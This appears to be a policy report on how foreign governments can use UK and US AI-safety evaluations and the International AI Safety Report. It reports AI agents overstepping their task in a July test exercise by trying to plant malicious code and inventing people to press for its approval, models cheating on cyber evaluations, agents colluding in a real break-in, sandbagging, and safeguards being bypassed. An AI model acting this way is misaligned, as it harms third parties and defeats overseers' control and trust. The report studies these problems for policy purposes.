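When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it wanted the research to inform policy abroad as well as at home, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it announced closer research partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. It attributes the developers' cooperation to the quality of its tests. Developers probably also cooperate because they can mention the testing in their system cards.

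In 2024 UK AISI said it focused on systems likely to match or beat the best available. If it still chooses models this way, a Norwegian bank using a cheap, older model for customer service is unlikely to find an AISI report on that model.

### What it publishes

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The tests cover cyber security, chemistry and biology, unsupervised work, the ability to escape human control, safeguards, and effects on society. Some are question sets that a computer can mark, and others are trials with people. In one trial, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. The institute also found ways around the safeguards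 of every system it tested.

The institute's report is useful background for a regulator, but it combines results and is not intended to compare models or developers. Models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2025, up from just over a tenth in early 2024, but the report does not identify which model a bank should worry about. The figures are also dated, because the report covers no model released after October 2025. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend.

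Reports on single models are much rarer. By December 2025 the institute had published two, both written jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A post in November 2025 covered alignment tests of three Claude models. Between April and October 2026 the institute added four single-model reports, on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, bringing the total to six in about two years. Comparing six with 30 is a little unfair, because the 30 models include some that were already on sale when the institute opened, but most of its tests of particular models never became a public report.

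The institute's list of publications includes no joint pre-deployment report on an American model since the 2024 reports. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was preliminary. All four of the 2026 reports are about some form of hacking, so a health ministry that wants to know what a particular model can do in biology still has to consult the developer's system card.

Some of the institute's other findings, such as those from its sabotage tests of Mythos 5, appear in the developers' system cards. When a finding appears only there, the developer decides how prominent it is. The institute shares other findings privately with companies, national security partners and "international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Australia has an agreement with the institute to share research findings. A government without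 such an agreement may have only the public reports. If there is no public report on a model, that government cannot tell whether the institute tested the model and found nothing alarming or never tested it.

### Mythos Preview and a weakly defended network

In April the institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack from start to finish. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with a search for weaknesses, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

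Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A regulator could not tell from these counts which model was the better attacker.

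*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. Some of the increase from April could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A power company reassured by the April version's failure on Cooling Tower would have had outdated information within about a month. That failure had also given little information about industrial equipment, because the April version got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the simulation.

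The institute also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better. In July the institute warned more generally that low-budget tests can understate cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

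In other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The network had no defensive software and nobody to stop an intruder. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

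The Norwegian bank regulator could have used this result straight away to warn small banks with old, poorly monitored networks that an intruder with such a model might take over the whole network without days of expert work. It could also have asked them how they would notice an intruder moving from one system to the next. The result does not help the regulator estimate how often attackers would get into a bank's network, or whether a large bank's security team would catch them. "3 out of 10" does not mean that Mythos has a 30% chance of taking over a given bank.

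### GPT-6 Astra and a hardened network

In April, the institute expected that networks without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models, and it built harder ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest so far, Zero Energy. Its builders did not plant a way in, although they had done so for The Last Ones, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

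*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on the institute's technical report to describe Zero Energy, a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have a separate directory of users and permissions. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs protective software on its computers, and reserves a workstation for administrators. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. A model started on one machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. It had to recover the research administrator's scrambled password, which would give it control of the research systems.

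GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure fault stopping the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is much less of a concern than in April, because 12 successes out of 12 suggest a true rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. The two successful models worked out how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

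The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its median time was 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. A regulator should take these numbers from the technical report if possible. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives less than a third of the median time, so it may refer to an unusually fast run.

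The institute lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real company. Those in the table matter most to a bank.

| Condition in the test | What it means for a bank |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | The result does not apply to the service that ordinary customers buy |
| No person or AI responded to alerts | A bank with a good security team might stop the attack |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | A bank that uses it may be harder to attack |
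| The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Newer updates may close some of the routes |
| No cloud services, real users or old software | A real bank has weaknesses and defences that the test left out |
| No human guided the model | A skilled attacker working with it might do better |

The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore poor evidence of how well a bank's outer defences would hold, but better evidence of what happens once an attacker can reach the internal services. The two models still had to work out how to get the administrator's password from there.

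The security firm Irregular got a more reassuring result for GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the firm saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on the firm's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If those tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, as their name suggests, monitoring may be the defence that has weakened least.

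The December result justifies tougher questions from the Norwegian regulator than the April result did. Banks can no longer assume that separate networks and encrypted traffic will keep out an attacker who has such a model without its safeguards. The regulator could ask each bank who responds to an alert at night. An attack of median length that began at 5 p.m. would finish at about 8:30 the next morning, before some security teams had started work. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. A foreign regulator could reasonably pass on that advice.

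The regulator can't conclude that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could repeat the attack, because the institute had turned off OpenAI's safeguards, which might block it. The regulator also can't conclude that Anthropic's or Google's models are safer, because the institute has not yet published results for them on this network.

Safeguards also protect banks only while attackers lack an equally capable open-weight model. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, the gap the institute estimated in July, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would arrive between January and April 2027, and attackers could train it to stop refusing requests. This projection is rough, because the institute measured the gap with other tests and older models. But the regulator can plan around these dates, which it could not get from either evaluation alone.

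### An unreliable supply

The regulator cannot count on a similar report for the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without giving it to UK AISI. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review future frontier models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request to keep them from British testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

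That policy might also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But news of Anthropic's refusal came about two weeks before news of the White House request, so the company may have made its own choice. If so, it could keep refusing even if Washington changed its policy.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had changed its policy and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may share their models but are not obliged to. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. He had lobbied for the change, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would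 last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

British law does not appear to let the institute compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that the institute had no such power, and the reports of the October settlement do not mention a new one. If a developer refuses, the institute can still buy access after release like any other customer, but it could not repeat the Zero Energy experiment with the safeguards off.

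The institute also had to interrupt its own work. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July cyber exercise with seven models and 122 runs. The testers had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute identified. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

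The institute's security staff noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. But they were relying on general monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 all came out during the pause. Other work continued, including the simulations of attacks on software suppliers that the institute published on 28 September.

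In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules. This set-up mistake and the router error in Zero Energy both occurred in the institute's major cyber tests within a few months. UK AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A count of successes may therefore include some that were partly due to a flaw in the test. Foreign regulators know about these problems only because the institute disclosed them, and they cannot access the test networks to look for others. The institute has said it intends to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the July incident.

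## What does the US government publish, and what does it withhold?

UK AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, publishes detailed evaluations of Chinese models that any government can read. It tests American models too, but nearly all of those results stay with US agencies and the companies.

### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI started with several DeepSeek models in September 2025. It followed with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) that summer. The developers had released the weights of these models or, for Kimi K3, were about to. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it rented, so a foreign government could repeat the tests that use public questions.

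CAISI's results cover political content as well as ability. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in Chinese, the answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI did not test Norwegian, so a Norwegian ministry would have to translate similar questions and ask them itself.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is especially useful because it covers cyber abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, and Z.ai, the model's developer, published no results on any of the three. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on it, which would somewhat reassure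 a bank that wanted to use it to handle email. As with other open-weight models, anyone who hosts it can remove its refusals.

The report's cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI finished this version at least 31 days after the model's release.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. For a bank with a poorly defended network, this result matters more than the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, because attackers need only one model that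 is good enough.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint evaluation and 21.4% in CAISI's own report. The later page does not explain the difference, which may come from a change in the set-up. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that their abilities differ.

### Why American models appear only as comparisons

The most recent full report on an American closed model appears to be *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI published in December 2024.

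CAISI has done much more testing since then. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies may take part, including in classified settings. The 40 evaluations appear to have been done under agreements of this kind. If so, the two joint reports from 2024 may be the only evaluation reports that foreign governments can read in full.

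CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the older agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the government did not disclose the details of the new ones. Six days after the May announcement, Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, had taken the page down without explanation.

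The US government publishes some results on American models as comparisons in reports on other models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, lists scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' filters switched off. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking challenges. Other governments can therefore find the US government's own measurements of Mythos Preview in this report, but it doesn't cover how well the model's safeguards work.

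This pattern has ordinary explanations. CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release, and the company may cooperate only if the results stay private. CAISI also tracks international competition in AI, which gives it a reason to publish on Chinese models. But it belongs to a department that promotes American industry. That doesn't make its scores wrong, but foreign readers learn far more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

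### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. Unlike a simple average, this method accounts for some tasks being harder than others.

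In the version CAISI chose, the chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, so three mathematics tests together count as much as one cyber test.

CAISI then converts ability into a score on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

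To estimate the lag, CAISI this time used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, plotted the models' scores against their release dates, and drew a trend line through the leading models. The estimated lag was eight months, which puts V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5. This is an average, and the lag varies a great deal between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
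| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Olympiad and research science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three competition mathematics tests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

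V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead in mathematics, but far behind in the first three rows. A bank moving old software to a new programming language should therefore expect a large lag, though a laboratory asking science questions might notice none.

The evaluation's most useful lesson for readers of system cards is that a developer's choice of tests can make its model look stronger. V4 Pro looked roughly level with the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, but it fell behind on benchmarks from CAISI's suite that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek didn't need false numbers to create the better impression, and CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, the one test it repeated as a check. All three models in the table score 90% or more on that test and in mathematics, which leaves little room for differences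 between them.

CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. Its comparison chart is less even-handed, because one half shows the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and the other shows only the benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged. Officials should use the full table instead.

Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

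### Private questions and a narrow cost comparison

Two of the three largest gaps come from datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, which leaves CAISI open to criticism. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 questions private. A reader in Norway can't tell whether either set contains tasks that happen to suit American models.

CAISI uses private questions because a model can't have memorised them from its training data. V4 Pro also fell well behind on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes elsewhere as public, so the lag does not come only from private tests. The hacking score is an estimate, though, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks.

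CAISI's other defence is that it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in its set-up. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence for the results on longer tasks, in which a model uses tools and its score depends partly on CAISI's software and spending limit. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons.

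The cost comparison is much narrower. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It says it excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It also dropped two benchmarks for technical reasons and counted only the tasks that both models solved. But a hospital pays for failed attempts too, and if it ran V4 Pro on its own servers, it would not pay DeepSeek's listed prices.

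### The classified review

Foreign governments may never see the results of the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. According to the Federal Register text, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". After the classified tests, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials, including the national cyber director, and decides whether the model's cyber abilities exceed the threshold.

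If they are, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access, and the two choose the trusted partners together. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order does not define "covered frontier model", and the Federation of American Scientists notes that it also gives no criteria for trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a large developer declines to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

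On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

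### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four government bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release models, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

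The government's first response came quickly, but almost everything in its 132 pages was blacked out, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group then narrowed its request to four items: the framework itself, its legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

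On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it refused despite a September agreement with the group. The refusal came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail. One of the records is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited a draft of the executive order from May as the legal basis, but withheld that draft too. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

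The suit produced a description of the documents but none of their contents. According to the description, the messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. One of these messages may be the Commerce Department's late-June letter about Mythos 5, since the dates fit, but nothing released so far confirms this. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

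### The arguments for and against secrecy

The government argues that disclosing the framework "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cites a law on sharing cyber threat information, the privacy of presidential advice, and the confidentiality of the customer lists from which it took partners' names.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. The classified tests may use flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If a developer knew the exact threshold, it could train a model to score just below it. A list of companies with early access would show thieves where to look for the model. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government's own collection of model details and threat data could become a target.

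These reasons justify withholding test questions and partners' names much better than they justify withholding the rules of the review. Publishing who may request a review, what kinds of ability it covers and how a company can appeal would not teach anyone how to attack anything. CAISI already describes PortBench and publishes scores from it while keeping the tasks private. It has also published the hacking scores Mythos Preview achieved with the filters off, so the government evidently does not consider every such score too dangerous to release.

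The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. It also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Using independent assessors would take more time and money. A foreign government still couldn't read the assessments, but it would know that somebody outside the NSA had looked for mistakes.

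Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, called secret criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" in an email that Marcus published. Nothing released so far shows that officials have abused the process, but outsiders currently cannot tell a fair process from an unfair one.

### What a foreign government can infer from a secret review

If an American company tells the Norwegian health ministry that its new model has been through the US government's review, the ministry can infer that American agencies had a chance to examine the model's cyber abilities and that the company was still free to sell it afterwards. The review doesn't show that the model passed a safety test, because the order describes no pass mark. The NSA director decides only whether a model is capable enough to count as covered. A model below that threshold may be weak at hacking rather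 than safe, and a model above it can still be sold.

The value of the review to Norway also depends on how often it catches dangerous models, and that rate is secret. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one new model in five would seriously help attackers against Norwegian utilities. If the review led the government to block 80% of those models and 5% of the harmless ones, about 5% of the models that reached the market would be dangerous. If it blocked only 10% of the dangerous models and still 5% of the harmless ones, the figure would be 19%, hardly better than the 20% with no review. Without the real rates, a ministry cannot tell whether the review stops most dangerous models or only a few.

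American and Norwegian interests may also differ. Once American agencies have used the 30 days to repair their networks, they may reasonably decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. A Norwegian power company that runs different software doesn't get that time to prepare. The order's review concerns cyber abilities, so it gives the health ministry no information about whether the model invents drug doses.

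Norway might learn more through its intelligence services, although the White House's September hold on British testing suggests that even close allies can't count on this. The developer is a more promising source, because the order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers. Before signing a contract, the ministry could ask the developer whether the NSA designated the model as covered, which version the agencies tested, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The order provides for nondisclosure requirements, so the developer may be unable to answer. If so, the ministry should give the review little weight.

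## Can the International AI Safety Report guide a national deployment decision?

Any government can download the International AI Safety Report, including those that will never see the classified American assessments. A ministry can use it to decide which risks to worry about and what to ask a supplier, but not to decide whether to allow a particular model.

### Who writes it and who backs it

World leaders asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about a year after the first, and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

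According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content. Drafts received comments from senior scientists, civil society groups, an advisory panel nominated by governments, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. UK AISI and the Montreal research institute Mila provide the secretariat. The report summarises the science and makes no policy recommendations.

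Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of the report's panel. The countries include Britain, China, India, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, but not Norway or the United States. Bengio has said that the US commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reason is unclear. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes the administration's opposition to international bodies writing AI standards, but the Safety Report sets none. The lack of US backing is more a political loss than a scientific one, because many researchers at American universities still helped to write the report.

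Panel members from the countries backing the International AI Safety Report gave only technical feedback, and the text does not necessarily represent their governments' views. A Norwegian minister could cite the report as a careful summary of the research, but not as the agreed position of 29 governments.

Between the two editions, the team published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only those two. Neither update covers Mythos Preview or any later model.

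### How the cyber findings aged

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so even its newest evidence was about two months old when the report came out. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks was older.

That chapter cites 92 sources. The report marks 32 of them as industry-affiliated, meaning that a for-profit AI company published the work or employed more than half of its authors. Companies supply most of the evidence about real attacks. For the finding that state-linked groups use AI in hacking, the report cites two documents from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. Researchers outside the industry supplied three of the four benchmarks in the chapter's chart of progress. The chapter also cites three UK AISI publications, for points about test methods and open-weight models rather than for any named model's score.

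| Finding in February 2026 | Evidence and its age at publication | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot reliably carry out long attacks with many stages | Three research papers and the Claude Opus 4 system card, 7 to 30 months | In April, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world | Closest case: Anthropic's account of an intrusion that was 80–90% automated, about 3 months | In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
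| An AI agent found 77% of the flaws planted in real software | A US government competition, about 6 months | By the end of April, Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox |

The first finding held for about two months. The oldest paper behind it, on a hacking tool called PentestGPT, dates from August 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. The International AI Safety Report could only be as current as the research it surveyed, but it did warn that tests might understate what models can do. It noted that outsiders had reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-deployment tests had measured, by giving the models better supporting software.

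By the summer, the US government was treating cyber ability as a reason to hold models back. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #77* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July.

The Hugging Face attack made the second finding out of date. *AISN #79* reports that OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time and that they had been communicating and cooperating with one another (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). No criminal was directing them, but the February finding was about whether AI could carry out an attack without human help. A ministry that repeated the finding in an August briefing would have misled its readers.

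The section on loss of control needs a similar warning. In February, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio co-wrote, judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts that he co-chairs, found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in the Hugging Face incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition of loss of control, under which it is enough that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The two assessments therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but an official who had read only the February report would have been much less worried.

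Some of the cyber chapter has proved correct. The International AI Safety Report warned that overly strict filters could hamper defenders, and in July Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did block harmless programming requests more often.

### Whether to allow a named model

Suppose the Norwegian health ministry is deciding whether hospitals may use Fable 5.1. Anthropic released the model seven months after the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so the report contains no results for it. The ministry also can't assume that a finding about "current systems" applies to Fable 5.1, because that phrase refers to the systems of 2025.

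Publishing the International AI Safety Report more often would not solve the problem, because the report mentions individual models mainly as examples. It explains, for instance, that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The report does not judge whether Claude Opus 4 was safe enough to use, and it has no mandate to recommend that a country allow or ban the model. It also notes that risks may take different forms in different countries, depending on how people use AI and what institutions each country has.

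The ministry could not settle the matter by adding the latest test scores either. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and in real use. Some benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and no set of tests can cover every way a system might fail. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and in experiments some have scored below their ability.

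Two of the studies cited in the International AI Safety Report matter directly to a hospital. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The other covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. A small trial with Norwegian patient letters would help the ministry more than another general benchmark.

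### Which risks to prioritise

The 2026 edition is more useful for setting priorities, because it shows which risks have strong evidence behind them and which are still largely uncertain. The evidence for six of its eight risk areas was as follows in February.

| Risk | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and fake intimate images | Well documented, with little systematic data on how common or severe they are |
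| Manipulation of people's beliefs | Effective in experiments, with some documented real use |
| Cyberattacks | Strong evidence that criminals and states use AI, but an unclear effect on the number and severity of attacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models match experts on many knowledge tests, but the effect on real danger is very uncertain |
| Unreliable answers | Well documented, with failures still too common for many high-stakes uses |
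| Effects on jobs | No effect on total employment, but signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations |

The International AI Safety Report does not rank these risks, so a country has to decide which matter most in its own circumstances. The health ministry would probably look first at the risk of unreliable answers, and the energy ministry at the risk of cyberattacks.

The cyber chapter can also help a bank decide where to spend money. The International AI Safety Report judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that its contribution to data theft appeared limited. On that evidence, a bank would first train its staff to spot fake messages and tighten its identity checks. After UK AISI's results in April and December, it should also pay more attention to intruders moving through its network. More generally, it is sensible to start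 with the report's list of risks and check each one against what has happened since.

The list leaves out some reasons a government might restrict a service. The first edition also covered privacy, copyright and environmental impact, as Ali notes in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, and it discussed bias. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Italy restricted DeepSeek over personal data in 2025, and a regulator facing a similar case today would find little help in the second edition.

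### Which safeguards to demand

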